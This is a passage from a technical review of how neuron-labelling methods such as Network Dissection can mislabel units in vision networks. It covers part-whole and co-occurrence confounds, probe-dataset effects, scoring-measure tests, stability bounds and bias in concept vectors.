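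Concepts that never appear together cause the opposite problem. For one unit, beam search returned the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset is labelled with both concepts, so its response to that combination is unknown. Some images do show flowers in dining rooms, so there is evidence for the exclusion only in the case of flowers. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and applies the exclusion only to flowers.

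La Rosa and Gilpin counted how often the two searches found the same concepts and IoU but connected the concepts differently. Based on their percentages, this happened for about one in ten units in DenseNet161 and fewer than one in fifty in either ResNet18 or AlexNet. Not all of these cases necessarily involve an untested combination.

### Labels that cover the whole image

Scene and texture labels in Broden apply to every pixel of an image, so where a filter responds within the image gives no evidence about them. If each photograph has 50,000 pixels and a filter is on for 2,500 pixels in every bedroom and nowhere else, its IoU for "bedroom" is 2,500 / 50,000 = 0.05, above the 0.04 cut-off. The score would be the same if those pixels were on the pillows, the carpet or the ceiling. For these labels, the pixel count therefore works like an image-level score and has the same problems with co-occurring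 concepts.

A filter that responds to pillows should normally score higher for "pillow" than for "bedroom". The risk of a wrong label is greater if the right word is missing from the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept that Broden lacks, and a filter for such corners could easily be labelled with the name of a room. The cut-off limits this error. To reach 0.04 for a scene, a filter has to be on for more than 4% of the pixels in that scene's images, about eight times its average rate, and a filter for something small will rarely be on for that many.

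### When the object outscores its part

A part overlaps its object by definition, and the size of a filter's mask can decide which of the two labels the filter gets. Suppose a filter responds to a cat's leg, and its mask contains the whole leg and lies entirely inside the cat. If the leg has $p$ pixels, the mask $m$ and the cat $o$, then the mask's intersection over union is $p/m$ with the leg and $m/o$ with the cat.

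$$IoU_{\text{part}} = \frac{p}{m} \qquad IoU_{\text{object}} = \frac{m}{o}$$

The object wins if $m/o > p/m$. Multiplying both sides by $m$ and $o$ gives $m^2 > po$, so the object wins whenever

$$m > \sqrt{p \, o}$$

For a leg of 100 pixels on a cat of 1,600 pixels, the limit is $\sqrt{160{,}000} = 400$.

| Filter's mask (pixels) | IoU for "leg" | IoU for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.06 | leg |
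| 200 | 0.50 | 0.13 | leg |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.31 | cat |
| 800 | 0.13 | 0.50 | cat |

At 500 pixels the filter is labeled a cat detector, although it covers the whole leg and less than a third of the cat. The extra 400 pixels may be just blur around the leg.

Simpler scores than IoU would not solve the problem, because each favors one concept. The share of the filter's mask that lies inside the concept is always 1 for "cat", so this score never ranks the part above the object. The share of the concept's pixels on which the filter is on is always 1 for "leg", so this score never ranks the object above the part. IoU avoids both biases for the pet neuron of Oikarinen and colleagues, but that neuron is active on exactly the pets, which corresponds to $m = p$ in the leg example. IoU loses this advantage as the mask spreads beyond the part.

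Real masks are often worse placed than the derivation assumes. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit's response may not be centred in its receptive field, which can shift the enlarged map by a few pixels. With a mask of 300 pixels, "leg" scores 0.33 and "cat" 0.19. If the mask shifts so that it covers only half of the leg but still lies inside the cat, "leg" drops to 50 / 350 = 0.14, and "cat" scores higher even though the mask is well below the limit of 400 pixels.

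A filter that detects a part is more likely to get the right label if many kinds of object have that part than if only one does. Suppose the filter is on for the same 500 pixels around a leg in one photograph each of a cat, a horse and a cow, all of the same size. The score for "leg" stays at 0.20 because the label applies to all three animals. The score for "cat" falls to 500 / 2,600 = 0.19 because the responses to the horse and the cow now count against it, so "leg" wins narrowly. With only two animals, "cat" would still win, at 0.24. This works only if annotators have labelled the part wherever it occurs.

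If a part has no label, a unit that detects it can be matched only to the label for the whole object. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the leg of a wooden stool. Its IoU for "chair" might be too low to count as a match. For example, a mask that covers 50 of an object's 1,600 pixels has an IoU of only 0.03. The unit then looks uninterpretable, even though it detects something quite specific.

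Zhou and colleagues also varied the activation threshold, which changes $m$ directly. The share of activations counted as "on" ranged from 0.25% to 4%, with 0.5% as the standard setting. At looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. At the standard threshold, one unit was selective for paintings and another for horses, but "brown" became the best label for both once the threshold was loose enough. A larger mask favours a concept that covers more pixels, much as it does with a cat and its leg, although brown regions don't contain whole horses. Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the threshold tight, which is sensible, but the label still depends partly on the setting.

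### Coarse activation maps

The mask of a small part is usually too large because the activation map has few positions. Many late layers produce maps of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, one position covers 1,024 pixels in a 7-by-7 map and 256 in a 14-by-14 map, so even a single position covers more than the 100-pixel leg.

Suppose one position in a filter's activation map responds to the leg and its neighbours are at zero. Bilinear interpolation turns this response into a spot whose size depends on how far the activation exceeds the threshold. The spot covers about 0.6 of a position's area at twice the threshold and about 1.6 at four times the threshold. In a 14-by-14 map, this gives a mask of roughly 160 to 410 pixels, so the filter would nearly always be labelled a leg detector. The same response in a 7-by-7 map gives a mask of roughly 630 to 1,650 pixels, so the filter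 would be labelled a cat detector only because of the layer's lower resolution.

Fong and Vedaldi found that the 7-by-7 maps from GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer reproduced segmentation masks less well than VGG16's 14-by-14 maps. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14-by-14 maps did better than VGG16. They attribute the difference to spatial resolution, which is convincing because changing the GoogLeNet layer reversed the result.

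Vision transformers have a version of the same problem because they cut the image into square patches. A patch can contain several parts, and a part can extend over several patches (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, 2025). In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar (2026) examined more than 26,000 patches from DINO, a vision transformer that learns without human labels. Patches that straddled the boundary between two parts had less clear-cut features than other patches, and a program that grouped patches into parts assigned them with lower confidence. To address this, Rawlekar takes the boundaries from a separate image-segmentation program and averages DINO's features within each region.

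### Concept vectors from pixel labels and image labels

Fong and Vedaldi's concept vectors show how the kind of label affects which concepts a network seems to confuse. They took the vectors for AlexNet's fifth layer from both of their tasks, segmentation (pixel labels) and classification (image labels), and found each vector's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. These are the three nearest concepts for each of their examples.

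| Concept | Nearest with pixel labels | Nearest with image labels |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |
| house | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |
| street | no pixel labels | sidewalk 0.74, streetlight 0.73, license plate 0.73 |
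| bedroom | no pixel labels | headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84 |

With pixel labels, the vector for "dog" is closest to those for other animals, which Fong and Vedaldi describe as similarity of category. With image labels, it is closest to the vectors for parts of a dog, and "bedroom" is closest to the furniture found in bedrooms, which they describe as a relation between a thing and its components. The angle between "bedroom" and "headboard" is only about 26 degrees.

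The two training procedures partly explain this. The pixel-label vector for "dog" was trained only on images that contain a dog, to separate the dog from the grass or sofa around it, so it was penalised very little for also responding to cats. The image-label vector was trained on equal numbers of images with and without dogs, so it was penalised for responding to cats, but it could use evidence from anywhere in the picture. A vector for "bedroom" trained this way can do well by responding to headboards, because a headboard is good evidence of a bedroom.

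This suggests that training on pixel labels can confuse a concept with things that look like it, while training on image labels can confuse it with its parts and with things that often appear alongside it. The labels may not be the only cause, because the two procedures also used different images. Adding cat photographs to the pixel-label training would probably have moved "dog" away from "cat". The table also covers only five concepts, which Fong and Vedaldi picked as illustrations, and they claim only that the two kinds of vector capture slightly different relationships.

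Pixel labels also didn't separate parts from objects. After "cat" and "horse", the nearest concepts to "dog" are "muzzle", "ear" and "tail", all with similarities of 0.72 or 0.73. The highest similarity in the pixel-label column is between "wheel" and "bicycle", which makes sense because wheels take up much of a bicycle and their pixels have both labels.

The vectors seem to encode colours in the same way. When Fong and Vedaldi subtracted the "green" vector from the "grass" vector, the nearest concepts to the result were "earth", "path", "brown" and "sand". Most "grass" pixels are also "green" pixels, so part of the "grass" vector plausibly encodes the colour. The similarities are low, at 0.22 or less, so this is only weak evidence.

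### How many filters respond to parts

The part-whole derivation shows that a filter labeled "cat" could be a leg filter, but not how common leg filters are. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) was an early and unusually careful attempt to count part filters. Earlier papers had claimed, mostly from a few striking images, that filters often respond to parts.

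They used an AlexNet that other researchers had trained to detect objects, and PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which annotators had marked the parts of objects. After dropping very small and rare parts, they had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. For each filter, they took every local peak in the activation map and drew a box around its receptive field. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the box around a real part was at least 0.4. They scored each filter by average precision (AP), which is close to 100 if the filter's strongest responses find every instance of the part and nothing else.

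A fifth-layer receptive field covers most of an object, so its box is much too large for a part such as an ear. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained a small correction for each pair of filter and part to move and resize the boxes. This largely removes the problem of coarse maps, because a filter can score well on a part as long as it responds at a consistent position relative to that part. Without the correction, the best single filter for each part reached an average AP of only 6.1 in the fifth layer, and only large parts were detectable. With the correction, the average rose to 19.0. Combinations of filters, which a search procedure chose separately for each part, reached 24.2. The setup also made detection easier because the network's input was only the cropped object and the images came from its own training set.

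Only 34 of the 105 parts had an average precision (AP) above 30, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call a generous threshold. For 71 parts, some combination of filters found more than half of the examples, but many of these combinations also responded to a lot of other things. Parts that were larger relative to their object tended to have higher AP, with a correlation of 0.7.

| Part | AP in layer 1 | AP in layer 5 |
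|---|---|---|
| bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
| bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 |
| cat's ear | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 |

First-layer filters can respond only to things like edges and patches of colour, yet one of them has an AP of 73.0 for bottle bodies. This is probably because a bottle's body fills most of a cropped bottle, so a box in the middle is a good guess once the correction has enlarged it. A high AP for a large part, such as a torso or a bottle body, is therefore weak evidence that a filter responds to that part. The evidence is stronger for heads and wheels, because their AP rises steeply between the first layer and the fifth.

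The second half of the study used human annotators instead. For each pairing of a fifth-layer filter with a kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten images with the highest activations and judged whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven. On average, 7% of the filters, or about 18 of 256, responded to a part of the given object, and another 3% responded to backgrounds such as grass or road. About 10% responded to something else, mostly colours and textures, but also pieces of a part, groups of several parts, or regions half on a part and half on the background. Most filters showed no consistent concept. Two annotators agreed on the type of filter in 79% of the cases they both judged.

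Regions of this last kind fit none of the usual labels. If a filter responds to a wheel together with the strip of road beneath it, "wheel" and "road" each describe only part of the region, and no mask in PASCAL-Part or Broden matches all of it.

Some part filters responded to the same part on different objects, such as wheels on cars and bicycles, and these are the filters that IoU would be most likely to label correctly. Another filter responded to wheels in car images, legs in cow images and paws in cat images. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to several things, or to one thing that people haven't recognised. All three parts touch the ground, so the filter might respond to the place where an object meets the ground, but nobody has tested this guess.

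People identified 59 of the annotated parts, compared with 34 identified using the AP score. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think this is because people saw only the ten strongest responses, while AP also accounts for missed parts and false alarms across the whole dataset. People also preferred narrower words, often writing "belly" or "back" for animals where PASCAL-Part has only "torso", so some filters may respond to only part of what the available label covers.

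Network Dissection labels far more units as objects than as parts. Among the 194 fifth-layer AlexNet units that people found interpretable, Zhou and colleagues count 114 object units and 16 part units. The part-whole effect may have contributed to this difference, but Broden also has two and a half times as many object labels as part labels, and part filters may simply be rare.

Filters that respond to parts are more common among the filters that matter most. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's map to zero and measured how much the network's score for the correct object fell. By this measure, about 9 of the 256 filters were important for any one kind of object, and 40% of those responded to a part, compared with 7% of all filters. They think this may explain why earlier papers overestimated the number of part filters, since people tend to look at the important ones.

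They also blacked out each part in the images. The parts whose removal lowered the score most tended to be the ones that filters detected well (a correlation of 0.65), but they also tended to be the largest (0.87). Blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture, so it is hard to say whether usefulness or size explains which parts the network learns. Wheels and heads support the usefulness explanation, because some of them take up only around a fifth of the object but still reach an AP of around 60 and matter a great deal for recognition.

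### Parts in vision transformers

Recent work on vision transformers finds more part structure than Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found in AlexNet, though mostly in combinations of features rather than single units. According to *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026), networks trained without labels already contain latent part-level structure. The paper's modified transformer adds tokens that collect information from the patches and restricts each attention head to its own share of the features, so that different heads specialise in different regions. On five segmentation benchmarks, it grouped pixels into parts better than all the existing methods it was compared with, by 12 points of mean IoU.

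Attention in these networks lets every patch draw on every other patch, so the features at a bird's wing can contain information about its head. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) calls this intra-object leakage. Because of it, a unit that is active exactly over the wing, and so has a perfect mask for "wing", could still depend on the rest of the bird. To prevent this, the paper first divides the object into parts, then processes each part separately with attention to the rest of the image blocked, so that a part's features can depend only on its own region.

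Isolating parts makes the boundaries between them matter more. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that context can't make up for an inconsistent outline when a part is isolated, so each part has to cover the same region of the object in every image. Its method divides objects into a few coarse parts and then into smaller ones, without part annotations. Blocking the context may also remove information the network needs, because some parts are unrecognisable on their own. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* gives this as one reason parts are hard to identify, along with the tendency to overlook a part in favour of the whole.

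## Why a high overlap score does not identify the driver

Similar concepts, shared pixels and coarse activation maps can all put the wrong word at the top of a filter's list. Anyone who concludes that boats drive a filter because "boat" has the highest IoU is assuming four things:

1. The vocabulary has a word for the driver.
2. In some probe images, the driver appears without the concepts that usually accompany it, and those concepts appear without the driver.
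3. The score ranks the right concept above near misses.
4. The same concept would win on another sample of images.

If all four are true, the label is probably right, but each can be false even when the IoU is far above the cut-off.

### Words the vocabulary lacks

Choosing the concept with the highest IoU is an inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that the best available explanation may still be false, because all the available ones may be false. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies this "bad lot" argument to Network Dissection. The evidence is the image region where a unit responds strongly, and the available explanations are the concepts with masks, which may not include the driver. The unit that seemed to respond to vertical rails is a likely example.

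People could name the regions themselves instead of using a fixed vocabulary, but Räz argues that the same region usually fits several concepts. Where people see a plane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He compares this with W. V. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can't tell whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because the two are always present together.

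The comparison with Quine's linguist makes the problem look harder than it is for filters. Seeing more rabbits will never help the linguist choose between translations, but a barred tube can appear without a plane, for example in a photograph of a ribbed metal pipe. If the filter responds to the pipe, "plane" is the wrong label. Räz himself expects that combining several methods and using synthetic datasets would partly overcome the problem. He doesn't think feature visualization, which generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, is enough by itself, because a person still has to decide what the generated image shows.

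The vocabulary can also include concepts that the network detects poorly. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18. After adjusting for how common each concept is, the median concept had an average precision of 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the median class of a scene classifier. For each of ten scene classes, they also examined the five concepts that an existing method ranked as most important. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", all five concepts (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder to learn.

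Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if the concepts it uses are easy to learn, though this doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The same reasoning applies to filters, because a single filter is one of the directions a linear classifier can choose. If the classifier can't find a concept using the whole layer, no single filter is likely to detect it well. The size of the gap between how well scene classes and concepts are learned is less convincing, because the scene classifier was trained on well over a million photographs, while many Broden concepts have only dozens or hundreds of examples.

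### Probe images that don't separate the concepts

If two concepts occupy the same places in every probe image, no score can distinguish them, because a score depends only on the activations and the labels, which would be identical for both. In practice, the concepts usually differ in a few images, but IoU gives those images no extra weight.

Suppose a probe dataset has 100 photographs of boats, 95 on the water and 5 on trailers, and each boat covers 2,000 pixels. One filter responds to hulls and activates on 1,000 pixels of every boat. Another responds to hulls only where they touch water, so it activates on 1,000 pixels in each of the 95 photographs on the water and on none in the other 5.

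$$IoU_{\text{hull}} = \frac{100 \times 1{,}000}{100 \times 2{,}000} = 0.5 \qquad IoU_{\text{hull on water}} = \frac{95 \times 1{,}000}{100 \times 2{,}000} = 0.475$$

Both filters get the label "boat" with nearly the same score. Only the five photographs of trailers distinguish the two filters, and they change the IoU by just 0.025.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much labels depend on the choice of probe images. They ran Network Dissection twice on the same layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier, once with 19,733 photographs from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both part of Broden. The same 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off in both runs. According to the published paper, 60 of these units received very different labels, while a supplement from the review stage lists 69. The counts may treat borderline pairs such as "car"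 and "bus" differently. On either count, about half of the labels changed substantially with the dataset. Only 24 units received the same word both times, although some others received synonyms such as "plane" and "airplane".

The supplement also gives the IoU of both labels on both datasets. These are four of the units.

| Unit | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 337 | water 0.072, boat 0.031 | boat 0.109, water 0.053 |
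| 383 | bed 0.069, curtain 0.064 | curtain 0.079, bed 0.010 |
| 239 | pool table 0.069, horse 0.011 | horse 0.171, pool table 0.000 |
| 257 | tent 0.042, bus 0.000 | bus 0.279, tent 0.005 |

Unit 337 is a real example of the confusion between boats and water. The network is the same and both datasets have masks for both concepts, so the reversal must come from the photographs or from how people annotated them. The scores don't show whether the unit responds to boats, to water, or to something where the two meet. Unit 383 is similar. A filter for hanging or folded cloth would fit both of its labels, though nobody has tested this.

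A polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things, could also get different labels on different datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this by testing whether both labels pass the 0.04 cut-off on the same dataset. Only 7 of the 69 units, including 337 and 383, met this condition, so the team concludes that polysemantic units don't explain the result.

The two collections use different names for some objects, which weakens the check. In 18 of the 69 cases, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and its score on ADE20K is zero. ADE20K labels these objects "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so the zero probably means only that the Pascal word has no masks there. Some of these units may respond to buses in both collections. Seven is therefore a minimum, and some of the disagreement comes from the vocabularies, not the images.

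Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the scene classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each image, with a penalty that favours short lists of concepts. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. Pascal probably contains few scenes like a hockey arena, so the simple model would select whatever concepts happened to appear in the images the classifier scored highest. For "corn field", only the Pascal list included "dog".

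Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. The photographs also differ in composition. In Pascal, pictures labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20K shows whole rooms. A filter for bedding and a filter for sleeping animals would be hard to tell apart on Pascal's bedrooms but easy on ADE20K's.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the scene classifier's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained classifier matched the original's predictions on 63.7% of images with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe images came from the same collection as its training images.

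Matching the probe dataset to the training images helps predict how a filter will behave on ordinary images, but it doesn't help much to identify the concept that drives the filter. If nearly all the boats in the training images are on water, a matching probe dataset will have the same correlation and few photographs that separate boats from water.

### What the tests of scoring measures cover

Equally similar concepts can tie on IoU, and an object can outscore its part. So even when the vocabulary includes the right word and the images are varied, the measure itself may score the wrong label higher. Oikarinen and colleagues addressed this possibility with two tests, which they ran on 18 measures.

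The Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test corrupt the labels of a unit's correct concept and check whether the score drops. The first removes half of the labels, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a concept that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled all the measures to run from 0 to 1 and counted a drop of more than 0.001 as a success. A measure passes if it succeeds on over 90% of units in both tests, for both real units and simulated ideal ones.

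Suppose an ideal unit is on for exactly the 100 images, out of 100,000, that contain its concept.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images with the concept ("recall") | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of concept images where the unit is active ("precision") | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy over all images | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

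Recall stays at 1 when the concept becomes too broad, and precision stays at 1 when it becomes too narrow. Accuracy barely changes in either case, because nearly all the images neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to this kind of imbalance. If the concept were present in more than a tenth of the images, every measure except recall would pass the Extra Labels Test.

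On real units, IoU fell as it should in 93.6% of cases with missing labels and 99.8% with extra labels. Recall never fell with extra labels. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell in only 59.2% of cases with extra labels, and the difference in mean activation between images with and without the concept fell in 59.8% of cases with missing labels. The choice of images also matters. Correlation passed both tests when calculated over a whole dataset, but failed the test with extra labels when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it from 25 highly activating images and 25 random ones.

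Real broader concepts, such as the category above the correct one, gave essentially the same results as random extra labels. A confounding concept is a different challenge because its labels are concentrated on the images where the unit is on. Suppose a filter responds to the waterline, where water meets something solid. The waterline appears in 200 images, but the response passes the activation threshold in only 100 of them, because hulls make sharper ripples than piers do. Boats appear in 95 of those 100 images and in 25 others. Counted in images, the IoU is then 100/200 = 0.50 for the waterline and 95/125 = 0.76 for boats.

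| Label | Images with the concept | Of these, unit on | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterline | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
| boat | 120 | 95 | 125 | 0.76 |

IoU would pass both tests on this unit, since removing half of the "waterline" labels lowers the score to about 0.33 and doubling them lowers it to about 0.25. Yet it still ranks "boat" above "waterline". The tests compare the correct labels only with damaged copies of them, not with the labels of a rival concept. Measures that use the full range of activations should do better here, because the weaker responses to piers would count in favour of "waterline".

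Oikarinen and colleagues discuss spurious correlation, which they define as a concept that all the highly activating images share but that also appears in images that do not activate the unit. They treat it as a label that is too broad, which the Extra Labels Test covers. That is reasonable as long as the probe dataset contains images that have the concept but do not activate the unit. In the example, these are 25 of the boat images, and without them "boat" would score 0.95.

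### Resampling the same images

The winning label might also be an accident of the particular images in the dataset. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng give the first mathematical guarantees on this point. They treat labelling as the inverse of machine learning, because it searches for a concept that matches a unit rather than a network that matches a human concept. The theory of how well results from a sample carry over to new data therefore applies to labelling too.

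Their faithfulness guarantee compares the concept $\hat c$ that wins on the probe images with the concept $c^*$ that would win if one could use every image in the population the probe images came from. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{sim}(f, \hat c) \ge \text{sim}(f, c^*) - 2r$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the true similarity between the unit $f$ and a concept, and $r$ is the largest error to expect in any of the estimated scores. For IoU,

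$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of concepts in the vocabulary and $m$ is the number of probe images in which the unit is on or the concept is present. A longer vocabulary makes $r$ larger, because more concepts have a chance to score well by luck.

With 1,000 concepts, a 95% guarantee and $m = 3{,}000$, $r$ is 0.042, so the top-scoring concept's true IoU is within 0.084 of the best. That margin is larger than many Network Dissection scores. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 53,000 images, nearly as many as Broden contains. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so actual errors are probably smaller. It also assumes a finite vocabulary and probe images drawn independently from one population. Yan and colleagues say that most existing methods, including Network Dissection, meet these conditions. For Broden, the population has to be a hypothetical larger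 version of the same five collections, with subjects such as boats photographed in the same ways.

The stability guarantee uses the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. The method draws a new dataset of the same size from the probe images, with repeats allowed, and labels the unit again. Yan and colleagues do this 100 times and count how often each concept wins. They then collect the most frequent winners until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and this set of concepts replaces the single label. If $K$ is the number of runs, $k(S)$ the number won by concepts in the set $S$, and $p$ the probability that one run picks the wrong concept, then

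$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

If concepts in the set win 95 of 100 runs, the right-hand side is about 0.95 when $p$ is 2% and about 0.44 when $p$ is 5%. On a ResNet-50, the procedure gave more stable and concrete labels with Network Dissection than with CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that location information makes Network Dissection more stable.

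The theorem also assumes that the vocabulary contains the right concept and that this concept's true similarity to the unit exceeds every rival's by a fixed margin. Both assumptions are in doubt when there is a confounding concept. The formula also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs, so a bias in those photographs affects every run.

Resampling cannot remove a correlation that is present throughout the dataset. If every boat in the probe images is on water, every boat in every bootstrap sample is on water too. For unit 337, "water" scored more than twice as high as "boat" on ADE20K, but "boat" scored twice as high as "water" on Pascal. Bootstrapping each dataset separately would probably give "water" nearly every time on ADE20K and "boat" nearly every time on Pascal, so both labels would look stable even though they contradict each other.

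Yan and colleagues open with the example of a chest X-ray network in which a neuron labelled "lung opacity" responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. Their guarantees would not catch this error if all the probe images with lung opacity came from that hospital. The guarantees do help with a different error, where a label scores highest by chance on a small sample, and the bootstrap can find such labels with little computation.

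### Comparing networks and asking raters

The weaknesses of the IoU score matter less for its main purpose, comparing networks, because the ranking is stable across cut-offs. Every network is tested on the same images and vocabulary, so the same correlations affect all of them. Zhou and colleagues found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They also found more in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on objects. Retraining an AlexNet from different random starting weights gave similar numbers.

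One of their comparisons is especially good evidence that the labels are informative. An AlexNet trained to add colour to grey photographs, which never receives colour as input, developed almost no units with colour labels. If the labels were mostly accidents of the probe images, this network should have had about as many colour units as the others. Comparing networks could still mislead if one network confuses boats with water more often than another, because the method would count a boat detector in both.

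Zhou and colleagues had raters vote on phrases for AlexNet's units without telling them whether a person or Network Dissection had produced each phrase. Positive votes for Network Dissection's labels rose from 37% in the first layer to 59% in the fourth and 71% in the fifth. In the fifth layer, 91% of votes for the human descriptions were positive. The human descriptions had an advantage, because the comparison included only units whose human description had already passed an earlier vote.

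Ratings of this kind can reveal that a label names something absent from the patches, but they are much less likely to reveal a confounding concept. Each rater saw 15 images, all of which activated the unit strongly, so no rater saw a boat that failed to activate it, such as one on a trailer. If the unit responds to waterlines, "boat" still describes most of the images. Even if only 70% of the waterlines that activate the unit belong to boats, a random set of 15 will contain at least 8 boats about 95% of the time, which is enough for a careful rater to accept the label.

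In the same study, one of the blended units from the randomly rotated layer matched heads. Its top patches looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than they suggested. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that top images can mislead because checking whether they contain a concept measures only recall, which never fell in the Extra Labels Test.

Rating images from the whole range of activations is better, but rare concepts make it difficult. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that labelling every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for each neuron-explanation pair. They also found that online raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one of 1,000 images, a single rater labelling all of them would wrongly report it in about 130 and correctly report it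 in at most one. To reduce the number of images needed, they sample some images more often than others and correct for the uneven sampling in the calculation. They standardise each image's activation and another model's estimate of whether the concept is present, multiply the two, and pick images with a large positive or negative product more often. They then combine several ratings of each image using Bayes' rule. The sampling alone cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

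This sampling also helps with confounding. An image that contains a rare concept but leaves the unit off has a large negative product, so the method picks it much more often than it picks a typical image. In the boat example, raters would see the trailers. *Beyond Top Activations*, the version of this work published in 2026, reports that the best labelling methods reach an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. Methods that ask a language model to describe the top images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions were too narrow.

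Even if every image is rated perfectly, the result depends on which photographs are in the collection. If none of them shows a boat on land, a filter for hulls and a filter for hulls on water can have the same activations on every image, in which case labelling cannot distinguish them.

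## Concept vectors trained on correlated concepts

Using all the filters in a layer doesn't remove the problem, because a concept vector depends on the photographs used to train it. If most photographs of boats also show water, the filters that respond to water help distinguish boat pictures from others, so training gives them weight. A concept vector labelled "boat" can therefore represent a mixture of boats and water, and the proportions can't be determined from the label.

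### How co-occurrence tilts a vector

Suppose that a boat in the picture shifts a layer's activations in the direction $u$, and that water shifts them in the direction $v$. Both directions have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so the layer itself keeps boats and water apart. Let $A$ be 1 for a photograph with a boat and 0 for one without, and let $B$ do the same for water. The activations are

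$$a = A\,u + B\,v + \text{noise}$$

The simplest concept vector is the average activation of the photographs with boats minus the average activation of those without. If the noise averages out to zero, the two averages are

$$E[a \mid A] = u + P(B \mid A)\,v \qquad E[a \mid \text{not } A] = P(B \mid \text{not } A)\,v$$

and their difference is

$$d = u + \left[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\right] v$$

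The bracketed term is the share of boat photographs that show water minus the share of other photographs that do. If these shares are 80% and 10%, the term is 0.7. The vector $u + 0.7v$ has length $\sqrt{1.49} \approx 1.22$, so its cosine is 0.7 / 1.22 = 0.57 with the water direction $v$ and 0.82 with the boat direction $u$. Before the vector is scaled to unit length, an empty lake scores 0.7 along this "boat" vector and a boat on a trailer scores 1.

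Collecting more photographs of the same kind only makes the estimates of 0.8 and 0.1 more precise. Changing the photographs without boats changes the vector, even if the boat photographs stay the same. If all the photographs without boats showed open water, the tilt would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the "boat" vector would point slightly away from water.

Most concept vectors come from a linear classifier, which can do better because it also takes into account how much the activations vary within each group. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, has a simple formula for this. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and the two groups are the same size. Water varies within both groups (a variance of 0.16 among the boat pictures and 0.09 among the others, or 0.125 on average), so the classifier trusts it less:

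$$w \propto u + \frac{0.7\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 0.125}\,v$$

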